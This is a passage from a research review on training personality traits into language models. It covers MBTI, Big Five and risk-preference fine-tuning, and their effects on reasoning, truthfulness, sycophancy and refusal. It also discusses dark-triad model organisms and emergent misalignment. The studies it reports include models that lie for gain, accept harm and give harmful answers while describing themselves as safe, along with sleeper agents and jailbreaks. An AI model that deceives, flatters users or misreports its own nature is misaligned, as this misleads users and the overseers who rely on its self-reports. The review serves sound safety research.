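The training had an effect that carried over into new tasks and persisted despite contrary instructions, which Liu and colleagues call a personality tendency. A model that has learned the feeling preference should give more weight to people and values, but deciding whether a remark about hot sauce means yes involves neither. The Feeling model may instead have learned a habit common in the feeling replies, such as leaving a question open or asking another one, while the Thinking model learned to commit to an answer. ChatGPT wrote both sets of replies, and such a difference could easily run through all 12,159 pairs.

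The strongest evidence for a habit is in an appendix, where Liu and colleagues repeated the training for the other three MBTI preferences on three of the models. Training toward introversion, intuition or perceiving made every model label more replies unclear and ask about films more often than training toward the opposite preference did. In Llama 3.2 3B, the introverted version asked about the film 89.9 percent of the time, compared with 17.6 percent for its opposite. The figures were 95.0 and 1.7 percent for intuition and its opposite, and 100 and 5.0 percent for perceiving and its opposite. The perceiving result fits the theory, since perceiving is usually described as including a wish to keep options open. It is harder to see why introverts and people who prefer intuition should both question a film recommendation. A single habit shared by the four sets of replies would explain all four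 results.

The reply format changed too. The task about speakers' commitment required a single label and nothing else. Llama 3.1 8B complied on 580 of 1,009 items before training. The Thinking version complied on 819, and the Feeling version on 77 because it nearly always added an explanation. A model trained on brisk replies might keep to a required format more often than one trained on discursive replies, whether or not it favors logic over values.

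An even simpler explanation for part of the machine result could be a preference for the letter B. The machine with one past result was always A and the one with three was always B, so a model that had only become more likely to answer B would seem to prefer the more familiar machine. In the lottery task, where the options were also A and B, Feeling training raised the choice of B in all four models, from 58.4 to 91.5 percent in Llama 3.2 3B. Thinking training lowered it in all four.

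The prompts give mixed evidence on whether prompting and training produce the same trait. In all four models, a Feeling prompt made the untuned model call fewer replies unclear, while Feeling training made it call more of them unclear. But the Thinking prompt also lowered the number, and by more. Both prompts contain the words "Make decisions" and tell the model to follow the required format exactly, which probably made every model more decisive. Comparing the prompts with each other removes that shared effect. In all four models, the Feeling prompt led to more unclear readings than the Thinking prompt and more choices of the more familiar machine, the same pattern as after training.

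So the models' idea of "feeling" seems to include some reluctance to commit, and researchers can share that idea. In the moral dilemma rubric from *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), a decisive answer based on a logical principle counts as thinking, while a response that dwells on the emotional context, and may also refuse to give a simple answer, counts as feeling. Defining the preferences this way makes decisiveness part of the trait, so the experiment can't separate the two. Even so, the idea alone explains little of the effect in Llama 3.2 3B, where the prompts moved the questionnaire scores twice as far as training did but barely separated the readings of indirect replies. Habit was probably the main cause of the largest changes, and what the models associate with the words probably contributed to them.

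The most informative control would change the training replies. Researchers could rewrite the pairs so that both replies commit to an answer, or both ask a question, and differ only in whether they reason from logic or from people's feelings. If the Feeling model still called most indirect replies unclear, that would be evidence against the habit explanation. Researchers could also train a model on pairs about neutral subjects, such as printer settings, where one reply commits to an answer and the other asks a question. If that model behaved like the Feeling model, they could explain the result without the MBTI.

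Some checks need no new training. Swapping the labels A and B would test for a letter preference, and Liu and colleagues already did this in their smaller follow-up experiments. Researchers could also add tasks where a trait and a habit would lead to different choices. For example, if a user describes a friend in danger, a model that cares about people should act quickly, while a model with a habit of asking questions would ask another one.

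### Training on the decisions themselves

Researchers know more precisely what a model has learned if they train it on choices instead of conversational replies. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, generated random pairs of lotteries and used a utility function to pick the preferred one. A utility function assigns a value to each amount of money, and its shape determines how much risk someone accepts. With logarithmic utility, for example, a coin flip between $100 and $200 is worth the same as a guaranteed $141 or so, so someone would choose a guaranteed $145 over the coin flip, even though the flip pays $150 on average.

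Wang and colleagues trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters toward six such functions, one of them strongly risk-seeking. The models picked the option favored by the target function in 85 to 98 percent of new lotteries after DPO, and in 58 to 97 percent after SFT. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not help the models follow the function. Plain instructions to be cautious or aggressive did change their scores on a 13-item questionnaire about financial risk, so prompting could make a model bolder, but training was much better at making it follow a particular function.

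The trained preference did not apply equally to every kind of risk. Wang and colleagues gave some of the DPO models a questionnaire about risk in five areas: money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. The models differed most clearly on money and less in the other areas. This may not be a failure, since the questionnaire's designers built it to measure each area separately, and a person who gambles may also wear a seat belt. But a developer who trains a model on lotteries and wants it to be careful with medication should test it on medication. The questionnaire also relies on self-report, so it can't establish what the models would do in those areas.

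Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, went further in separating a preference from the format used to teach it. They hope cautious AI agents would accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than gamble on rebellion. They wrote a constitution, a short first-person description of the desired character, which included a utility function that values a coin flip for $100 at about $38. One copy of a model was given the constitution and served as the teacher. A second copy, without the constitution, answered 960 open-ended prompts on topics such as personal finance and charity grants, and training adjusted its word probabilities toward the teacher's. The main test used menus of options with stated probabilities, a format that none of the training prompts had.

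For comparison, Dhoot and colleagues trained other copies directly on such menus, using SFT and DPO. They then tested all the models in new formats that hid the decision inside a larger piece of work, replaced numbers with words such as "likely", or required the model to act through a software tool. On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions averaged 90 and 95 percent correct choices, while the menu-trained versions averaged 46 to 57 percent. When asked to divide a budget freely, the menu-trained models often repeated their training template and put everything on the gamble, which was the opposite of the intended preference.

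The result didn't hold for two Gemma models, where menu training did as well as character training or better on the changed formats. The largest character-trained Gemma answered without calculating and was too cautious on every item designed to check the exact degree of risk aversion. The Qwen figures also make the method look better than it is because they come from the best of 12 constitutions.

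Constitutions that described the model ("I am risk-averse") worked better on all four models than constitutions that gave it procedures for particular situations, which bears directly on whether training instills a trait or a habit. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that a description lets the model infer what such a character would do in new situations. Their training also strengthened every model's stated preference for immediate rewards, which nobody had written into the constitution.

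### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

In *The Personality Illusion*, prompts changed what models said about themselves much more than what they did. Training can instead change behavior more than self-description. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples from one narrow field becomes harmful on unrelated subjects. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of data, including risky financial advice and computer code with security holes. Each trained model gave ten answers to each of 350 questions about discrimination, dangerous advice and other sensitive topics, and a judge model rated the answers.

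The models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice gave at least one harmful answer out of ten attempts on 87 to 93 percent of questions. When shown descriptions of a safe and a harmful AI system and asked which they resembled, they chose the harmful one 96 to 100 percent of the time. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice gave harmful answers to 65, 97 and 92 percent of questions, yet chose the safe description every time. Results for Llama 3.1 70B were similar. Versions trained on the first three datasets chose the harmful description 76 to 95 percent of the time, and versions trained on the other three chose the safe one 86 to 99 percent of the time.

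The descriptions may explain part of this. The harmful description in the paper's example refers to natural hierarchies between men and women, and a model that gives bad legal advice could reasonably not choose that as a description of itself. A second test avoided this problem by showing each model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asking which it would be more likely to write. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97 percent of the time when that answer was harmless and 14 percent when it was very harmful, so it usually picked the safer text, whether or not it had written it.

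The three fine-tuned models that chose the safe description still rated themselves as more misaligned than the original model did. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), their ratings were between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original. A sensitive enough questionnaire might therefore have given a warning, even though the choice between two descriptions did not.

Weckauff and colleagues also found one direction in the models' activations that separates harmful answers from harmless ones, and another that separates "misaligned" self-ratings from "aligned" ones. The two were nearly at right angles in every model, including those whose self-descriptions matched their behavior. This fits the idea that a model can acquire harmful behavior and a harmful self-image separately, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the directions come from different tasks. Activations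 for long answers to social questions and for short self-ratings would probably differ for many reasons.

In personality training, an unchanged questionnaire score doesn't mean the model's behavior is unchanged. If a developer trains a model on customer-service replies and its agreeableness score stays the same, the model may still treat customers differently.

### Decisions that take several steps

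Most of these tests end after one choice, while an AI agent may take hundreds of actions. A small tendency could grow over those actions, or it could vanish because the task leaves only one sensible option. SPACE contains one hint of growth. In 2,272 bargaining cases, the model answered a buyer's offer and a program replied, for up to three choices. The Feeling version of Qwen2.5 3B walked away at its first choice in 15.0 percent of cases and had walked away by the end in 48.2 percent. The untuned model's rate rose from 1.5 to 7.4 percent, and the Thinking version's stayed below 1 percent. The other three models almost never walked away after any training. In two similar experiments with feedback on films and travel, none of 72 comparisons was significant, but Liu and colleagues had written only two scenarios for each experiment.

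Few studies have tested personality-trained models on longer tasks. Krabbe and Shi had personality-trained models discuss who should lead a meeting over several turns, but they scored how recognisable the personalities were, not what the models decided. Dhoot and colleagues' tool test requires the model to take only one action.

Work on prompted agents suggests that personality's effect depends heavily on the task. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) set the personalities of agents that worked together on coding, research and bargaining. In coding, low agreeableness greatly changed how the agents talked to each other but had little effect on how many milestones they completed. Working code passes its tests even if the agents who wrote it were rude to each other. Training a trait into the weights could have similar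 effects, although it might also change choices that the agents never discuss.

Researchers now have better tools for answering this question. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) measures traits from what agents do and write in a large collection of real runs, and finds that each model keeps a distinct profile across tasks and across the software that runs it. *AgentHabit* (2026) profiles 18 models on 86 everyday tasks by recording behaviors such as whether they ask clarifying questions or search the web. Most GPT and Claude models state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models more often leave them unstated. The profiles remain recognisable on entirely different tasks.

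Both compare models that different companies built. Running the same profile on one model before and after personality training would show whether the Feeling model still asks questions when its task is to book a trip or fix a spreadsheet. It would also help determine whether the questions reflect a trait or a habit, because a model doing everyday tasks can be considerate in many ways without asking anything.

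## What does trait training do to reasoning, honesty and safety?

Li and colleagues tested their BIG5-CHAT models on eight standard benchmarks, naming the target trait in the prompt as in the questionnaire tests. They report that their 70B models reasoned better with high conscientiousness, high agreeableness, low extraversion or low neuroticism, and that psychologists have found similar patterns in people.

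### How much came from the trait?

The table gives the percentage of questions Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered correctly, averaged over the five traits, first for high trait levels and then for low ones. The untuned model had no personality prompt.

| Area | Untuned | Prompt only | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 46.6 | 41.7 / 42.1 | 50.0 / 48.9 | 42.8 / 42.0 |
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 50.8 / 46.9 | 63.6 / 62.2 | 52.7 / 60.5 |
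| Common sense | 53.7 | 58.0 / 60.0 | 79.4 / 78.0 | 53.0 / 62.8 |
| General reasoning | 54.0 | 45.4 / 49.6 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 39.5 / 47.1 |
| Truthfulness | 58.6 | 52.6 / 51.9 | 54.4 / 53.7 | 53.6 / 54.9 |

SFT raised the common sense score by about 25 points, but models trained for high and low trait levels scored only 1.4 points apart. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the training itself, not the trait level.

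The rise in the common-sense score after SFT probably doesn't reflect better common sense. The score averages two benchmarks, PIQA and CommonsenseQA. PIQA hardly changed (80.4 before SFT, 81.3 and 80.8 after), while CommonsenseQA rose from 27.0 to 77.4 and 75.2. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so guessing would score 20, and a model that scores 80 on PIQA is unlikely to score so close to that because it lacks common sense. More likely, the untuned model didn't answer in the form the scoring expected, and SFT happened to fix that. Without CommonsenseQA, the average of the paper's other eight scores was almost the same before SFT (56.2) and after it (56.6 and 55.8).

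### Why did neurotic models fail at mathematics?

High neuroticism had by far the largest effect on mathematics. It cut the score, which is based on two benchmarks, from 59.8 to 22.1 under DPO and to 29.1 under prompting, but left it at 59.4 under SFT.

| Model | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 80.6 | 39.0 |
| Prompt, high / low neuroticism | 26.0 / 89.4 | 32.1 / 34.1 |
| SFT, high / low neuroticism | 76.0 / 87.3 | 42.8 / 43.3 |
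| DPO, high / low neuroticism | 15.2 / 91.0 | 28.9 / 34.0 |

Most of the collapse is on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems where the model must write out a solution and get the final number exactly right. On MathQA, which is multiple-choice, the models trained to be neurotic lost at most 10 points.

One explanation is that the model was acting out incompetence. If the prompt describes the model as highly neurotic, it may write like someone who panics when asked to do arithmetic. The prompt alone caused most of the damage, so the untuned model must already have associated neuroticism with something that makes its answers worse. DPO, unlike SFT, trained the model to avoid certain replies. Those replies were calm and read much like step-by-step solutions, so DPO may have made the damage worse.

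A broken answer format is another possibility, and the smaller 8B model's results are good evidence for it. SFT toward nine of the ten trait levels cut that model's GSM8K score from 64.7 to between 0.5 and 20.2, while its MathQA score rose slightly. BIG5-CHAT replies are short and conversational, so the model may have learned to reply briefly and skip the working. After DPO toward high neuroticism, the 8B model's programming score fell from 60.4 to 0 on HumanEval but only from 54.6 to 52.0 on MBPP. Both benchmarks require short programs, so a model that had lost the ability to program would have failed both.

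The third explanation is drift, meaning that training moved the model so far from its starting point that it damaged unrelated abilities. DPO toward high agreeableness cut the 70B model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 74.5 to 34.3, where guessing would give 25. An agreeable character has no obvious reason to fail an exam, so acting is an unlikely cause. But a broken answer format could produce the same score.

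Researchers could separate these explanations by reading the answers. Anxious apologies would suggest acting, correct solutions in the wrong form would suggest a format problem, and confident but wrong answers would suggest drift. Researchers could also remove the trait's name from the prompt. In SPACE, where the prompts for general ability tests named no trait, training toward thinking or feeling barely changed the scores.

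### Do the traits work as they do in people?

The pattern in the 70B model is too regular to be noise. With five areas and three methods, each trait has 15 comparisons between high and low levels. High conscientiousness did better in 14 of them, low neuroticism in 14, low extraversion in 13 and high agreeableness in 11. The differences under SFT were small, though, averaging 4.0 points for conscientiousness, 3.2 for agreeableness, 2.5 for neuroticism and 1.1 for extraversion across the five areas.

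The parallel with people is much weaker. Li and colleagues cite research linking openness to cognitive ability, but openness made no clear difference to the models. They also cite research finding that agreeableness does little for analytical work, yet the agreeable SFT model scored 87.0 on GSM8K and the disagreeable one 74.5. The result for introversion depended on the method. A model prompted to be introverted scored 33.5 on GSM8K, compared with 80.8 for its extraverted counterpart, while a model trained toward introversion with DPO scored 90.4. If introversion itself affected arithmetic, both methods should change scores in the same direction.

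The effect of neuroticism also reversed in the smaller model. After DPO, the 8B model scored 71.9 on GSM8K when trained for high neuroticism and 3.0 when trained for low neuroticism. The low-neuroticism training may not have produced a calm model, since the model still scored high on neuroticism in one of the two inventories, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the trait.

The evidence for an effect on reasoning is strongest for conscientiousness, because the high level also did better on average in the 8B model after both kinds of training. Even so, the simplest explanation is that the model trained toward low conscientiousness was playing a careless character and gave the answers such a character would give, which it can do without its own reasoning getting worse.

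### Truthfulness and agreement with the user

Li and colleagues measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The untuned 70B model scored 58.6.

| Trait | SFT, high / low | DPO, high / low |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 55.2 / 52.8 | 54.6 / 54.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 55.6 / 50.8 | 64.6 / 38.5 |
| Extraversion | 54.5 / 56.7 | 46.0 / 65.3 |
| Agreeableness | 54.4 / 51.6 | 59.6 / 50.6 |
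| Neuroticism | 52.4 / 56.7 | 43.0 / 65.8 |

All ten SFT models scored below the untuned one, so the training itself seems to cause some loss, whatever the trait. Scores varied much more with DPO. Models trained toward high conscientiousness, low extraversion or low neuroticism beat the untuned model by 6 to 7 points, while those trained toward the opposite traits fell 12 to 20 points below it. In the 8B model, conscientiousness and extraversion had the same effects, but the effect of neuroticism was again reversed.

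Li and colleagues used the multiple-choice version of this test, which measures whether a model picks a true answer over a popular false one. They call it a test of hallucination, but a model choosing from fixed answers can't make anything up. The test also doesn't measure whether a model admits ignorance, invents a source or tells a user something it has good reason to think false. The careless model's 38.5 could also mean that it chose the answers a careless person would believe. Low scores here are a reason to check a model's factual accuracy, but they aren't evidence that it has become dishonest.

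Training for warmth more clearly reduces accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to give warmer replies and found that error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average.

One way warmth could lead to errors is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, studied sycophancy by prompting models instead of training them. They had 13 small models play 275 characters and presented each character with 4,950 messages in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often, with correlations of up to 0.87.

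In the same nine models, however, the average character agreed less often than the plain assistant. Llama 3.1 8B had a sycophancy score of 0.36 out of 1 with no character and 0.05 on average with one. Agreeableness and sycophancy had a correlation of 0.87 in that model, but a character one standard deviation more agreeable than average scored only about 0.07 higher. A developer who compared only the characters would conclude that agreeableness causes sycophancy, and would miss that the default assistant was more sycophantic than most of them. The messages also covered ethics, politics and personal choices, where agreeing with a user isn't necessarily untruthful.

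### Toxicity, bias and privacy

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*, tested the 16 MBTI types that Cui and colleagues had trained for Machine Mindset, in English and Chinese. The types performed about equally well on general knowledge and mathematics but differed on three safety tests, which covered hateful text (toxicity), judgments about whether sharing information violates someone's privacy, and stereotypes about groups (fairness).

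| Preference | Toxicity | Privacy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion over extraversion | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Sensing over intuition | Worse | Better | Better |
| Feeling over thinking | Better | Better in English, worse in Chinese | Better in English, worse in Chinese |
| Perceiving over judging | No clear change | Worse in English, better in Chinese | Better |

No preference was better on all three tests in both languages, so these results don't identify a "safe" personality. Zhang and colleagues discuss cultural differences as a reason for the reversals between languages. But the English models were versions of Llama 2, the Chinese models were versions of Baichuan, and the training text differed too, so any of these differences could explain the reversals.

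They also tried three jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The jailbreaks worked more often on English models with extraverted, intuitive or feeling types. But when they compared 11 models before and after their developers' safety training, extraversion had risen in 8 of them. The two findings are hard to reconcile, because safety training should not increase a trait that makes a model less safe. The rise in 8 of 11 models could also be luck, since 11 coin flips give at least 8 heads about 11 percent of the time.

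Activation steering gave mixed results as well. Moving one model from ISTJ to ISTP improved its privacy score by about 43 percent and its fairness score by about 10 percent in relative terms, but toxicity got worse in all three models that Zhang and colleagues steered this way. They acknowledge that research on people has found complex correlations between personality and safety rather than simple causes.

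### Separating the trait from the damage of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless and the target profile isn't antisocial. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that ordinary, widely used datasets had this effect, though a smaller one than harmful data. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that models trained on harmful advice shifted far more toward complying with harmful requests than models trained on correct advice.

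Without a comparison of this kind, it is hard to tell how much of a loss in safety comes from the trained character. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports that the average safety score of 95 models trained to play characters fell from 98.5 to 74.8 on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The risk varied with the character's traits, so the character probably made some difference, but much of the drop might have occurred with any fine-tuning.

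Researchers can separate the two by training another copy of the model on neutral replies to the same messages, with the same number of examples and the same settings. The total change then splits into two parts:

trait model − untuned model = (neutral model − untuned model) + (trait model − neutral model)

The change in a model's behavior after trait training combines the effect of fine-tuning itself with the effect of the trait. Comparing the model with a copy fine-tuned on neutral data helps separate the two. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests before training and 75 percent after training toward agreeableness. If the neutral copy refuses 77 percent, agreeableness accounts for only 2 of the 20 points lost, and fine-tuning itself accounts for the other 18.

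Training toward the opposite trait is a useful but weaker control. Zhang and colleagues' models can be compared this way because the Machine Mindset data comes in opposing pairs. Fine-tuning alone can't explain a gap between the two sides, but the gap doesn't show which side became less safe. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of their models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Errors rose by at most 3 points and sometimes fell by as much as 13. This is good evidence that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, made the warm models less accurate.

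*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) used a different control, comparing equal amounts of several kinds of emotional dialogue. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models complied with.

| Training data | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 59.7 | 36.7 | 94.3 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75.0 | 88.3 | 59.0 | 89.7 |
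| ESConv (emotional support) | 55.3 | 44.3 | 41.0 | 84.7 |
| Dialogues with disagreeable users | 36.0 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.3 |

The disagreeable speaker in this data is the user, and the model learns the replies, so the last row doesn't show that disagreeable models are safer. In a later experiment, Cheung and Yang paired disagreeable users with warm, calming replies, and compliance fell below the untuned level in all four models. A model may therefore be able to learn warmth without becoming more compliant if its training data includes disagreeable users.

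The scoring may exaggerate the benefit. A program counted a reply as compliant unless it contained one of about 30 phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Replies that calm an angry user often include an apology, so a model trained on them could score better partly by apologising more. Llama's result is consistent with this. Its compliance fell 43 points on this test, but its rate of harmful responses to a second set of prompts, many using jailbreak tactics, fell only 9 points.

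Refusals also need to be tested separately, because improving a related trait may not improve them. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) found that making models less sycophantic did not consistently make them better at refusing harmful requests.

For models that reason before answering, the effects of training can also depend on whether reasoning is turned on. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice with a growing share of subtly harmful examples. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three quarters of the examples were harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior got steadily worse as the share rose. A developer who trains a trait into a reasoning model should therefore compare it with the neutral copy in both settings, especially if customers can turn reasoning off to save money.

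## What happens when models are trained toward antisocial traits?

When a released model deceives someone, researchers rarely know which part of its training caused the problem. Some safety researchers therefore deliberately train a well-behaved model toward a known bad disposition and compare it with the original. They call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study under controlled conditions. Because they know what they added, they can track how it spreads to other behavior and test whether a detection method finds it or further safety training removes it. For example, researchers at Anthropic built "sleeper agents", models trained to follow a deceptive strategy, and tried safety techniques on them.

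Lulla and colleagues built their model organisms around the dark triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). Psychologists have measured these traits in people for decades, so researchers can compare a trained model with a human pattern. The team measured the human pattern first, then looked for it in the models.

### The human pattern

Of the 318 adults recruited online for the human study, 277 completed every task. Participants filled in the Short Dark Triad and an empathy questionnaire that distinguishes between recognising what others feel (cognitive empathy), caring about it, and enjoying their suffering (affective dissonance). They also played games about risk and control, and did two tasks that the models would do later.

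One task had 20 moral dilemmas, each asking whether to take a harmful action. In ten, the harm served a greater good, so a person who judges by consequences would accept it and a person with a firm rule against harm would not. In the other ten, the benefit was too small, so both would reject the harm. The second task was about lying. In three rounds, a lie earned the player more at another person's expense. In another three, telling the truth helped the other person and cost the player little or nothing.

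The researchers then tested how well all these measures together predicted each trait in people left out of the analysis. The measures accounted for 54 percent of the variation in psychopathy and 26 percent in Machiavellianism. For narcissism, the predictions were slightly worse than guessing the average for everyone, so the study gives no dependable human profile of narcissism for a model to match.

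### Thirty-six questionnaire answers

For the second study, Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on answers to older questionnaires about the three traits. The training sets were small, with 36 answers for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and up to 64 for psychopathy. Half the answers in each set agreed strongly with a statement and half disagreed strongly, so a habit of agreeing can't explain the results. They trained eight versions of each model, 56 in all: one for each trait, one for all three together, and four "light" versions trained on the opposite answers.

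The table shows average scores on the Short Dark Triad, from 1 to 5.

| Trained toward | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original models) | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

The light versions averaged 1.89 across the three scales, versus about 2.5 for the original models. The light and dark versions were trained on the same statements in the same format, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the gap between them. The Short Dark Triad shares no items with the training questionnaires, although different scales for the same trait often have similar content.

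The researchers trained the models with a general instruction to emulate the traits shown in earlier questionnaire answers, but they don't make clear whether the models also had this instruction during the tests. If the models did, some of the change may come from following the instruction rather than from the training itself.

### Accepting harm and telling lies

The effects also appeared outside questionnaires. The first two columns of figures show how often the models accepted a harmful action, as a percentage. The last two show the number of choices out of three.

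| Trained toward | Harm that both standards reject | Harm for a greater good | Self-serving lies | Honesty that helps someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.3 | 49.6 | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0 | 71.2 | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| Narcissism | 40.3 | 67.5 | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| Psychopathy | 50.2 | 70.6 | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| All three | 44.3 | 71.9 | 1.44 | 2.31 |

Training on all three traits roughly doubled the models' acceptance of harm that both standards reject. It also raised the number of self-serving lies by about 40 percent. It barely changed the models' honesty in rounds where honesty helped someone else, except that the narcissistic versions became much less honest.

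The two kinds of dilemma also make it possible to ask why a model accepts more harm. The psychologists who designed this method estimate two quantities:

weight on consequences = (share of pointless harm rejected) − (share of useful harm rejected)

reluctance to harm = (share of useful harm rejected) / (1 − weight on consequences)

For the original models, the weight given to consequences is 0.777 − 0.504 = 0.273, and the reluctance to cause harm is 0.504 / 0.727, or 0.69. For the models trained on all three traits, the figures are 0.557 − 0.281 = 0.276 and 0.281 / 0.724, or 0.39. The trained models therefore gave consequences about the same weight as before but were much less reluctant to cause harm, which looks more like callousness than a stricter concern with outcomes. A new tendency to answer yes would produce the same figures, though nothing in the balanced training data would obviously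 teach it.

All of these were single answers about hypothetical situations. The models picked a number or chose whether to act, and nobody lost money when they lied. Lulla and colleagues left out the risk games because they need many turns. They also say that the trained models had adapted too closely to the short answers in their training data, so they were of limited general use and followed instructions poorly. Such a model could hardly show whether a dark disposition would lead an AI agent to deceive its user during a long task.

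### Do the models mirror people?

Lulla and colleagues conclude that the models' profiles closely mirror human ones. Some of their figures support this, but others contradict it.

| In people | In the trained models |
|---|---|
| Enjoying others' suffering goes most strongly with psychopathy | It rose most after training toward Machiavellianism |
| Accepting harm for a greater good goes with Machiavellianism | It rose to between 67 and 72 percent whatever the target |
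| Neither lies nor dilemmas helped predict psychopathy | Training toward psychopathy raised both lying and acceptance of harm |
| Self-serving lies go with narcissism | The narcissistic versions lied most |
| Recognising others' feelings goes with narcissism | It rose most in the narcissistic versions, from 3.62 to 4.16 |

The two matches both concern narcissism, the trait that the human measures couldn't predict in new people.

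The Short Dark Triad scores are a more serious problem for the claim. All four dark versions scored highest on Machiavellianism, whatever their target, and in all four, psychopathy rose the most from its starting level. The versions trained toward Machiavellianism scored higher on psychopathy than those trained toward psychopathy.

Some kinds of training may have worked better than others, and some scales may move more easily. Subtracting the average for each kind of training and each scale from the nine scores of the single-trait versions removes these differences and leaves the part specific to the target trait. That part was 0.05 points for Machiavellianism, 0.04 for psychopathy and 0.22 for narcissism, compared with an average rise of 1.2 points. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to all three traits, though narcissism was slightly more distinct, as it is in people.

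One general "bad character" would explain that result at least as well as three separate human traits. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because all three training sets contain statements about manipulating people, so even the models trained toward narcissism were trained to give Machiavellian answers.

### Emergent misalignment

The main rival to the human explanation is emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behavior from narrow training to unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 6,000 examples were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes. Its answers were misaligned 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely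 disappeared when Betley and colleagues changed the apparent intention behind the code by presenting nearly the same flawed examples as material for a security course.

One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about who is speaking. Someone who secretly adds security holes to a customer's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways too, and the model's pretraining data describes many such people. Similarly, 36 cynical questionnaire answers would suggest a generally bad speaker, who would also lie for money and accept pointless harm. Training on dark triad traits would then be one of many ways to bring out the same character.

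Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B support this explanation. Nadaf gave the original model the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded the directions in which its activations differed. Blocking these directions during harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. However, the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in its training data, which may be why the misalignment didn't spread. The model's written answers also didn't reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the security course.

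*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Harmful training strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters people use to get around safety rules. Adjusting a single feature could make a normal model misaligned or bring a misaligned one almost back to normal.

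*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against the idea that models learn a general evil character. Trained models gave more harmful answers to questions that lay closer to the training data in the original model's activations, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only prompted to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average. When the researchers identified a "misalignment direction" in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model's misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

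The correlation looks stronger than it would for single questions, because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 and report the layer where the correlation was highest. But the other results are hard to reconcile with the idea that any bad data would switch on a single evil character. They are also a reason for caution about the dark triad models. The Short Dark Triad consists of statements to rate, as the training data did, so this account would predict a large effect on it.

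In the broadest benchmark so far, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior on subjects outside the training data. Matched training on good answers had almost no harmful effect. One shared component accounted for 77.5 percent of the variation in how much the eight behaviors changed, and a second, mostly deception, for 9.8 percent.

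The 77.5 percent figure is weak evidence on whether different data produce different characters or a single bad one, because Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average before the calculation. This left mainly differences between models, so the component shows that a model which changes a lot in one way tends to change a lot in others. Comparisons between fine-tuned models show more variety. Among pairs with identical scores on the usual eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Weckauff and colleagues also found that harmful models gave different answers about whether they were harmful.

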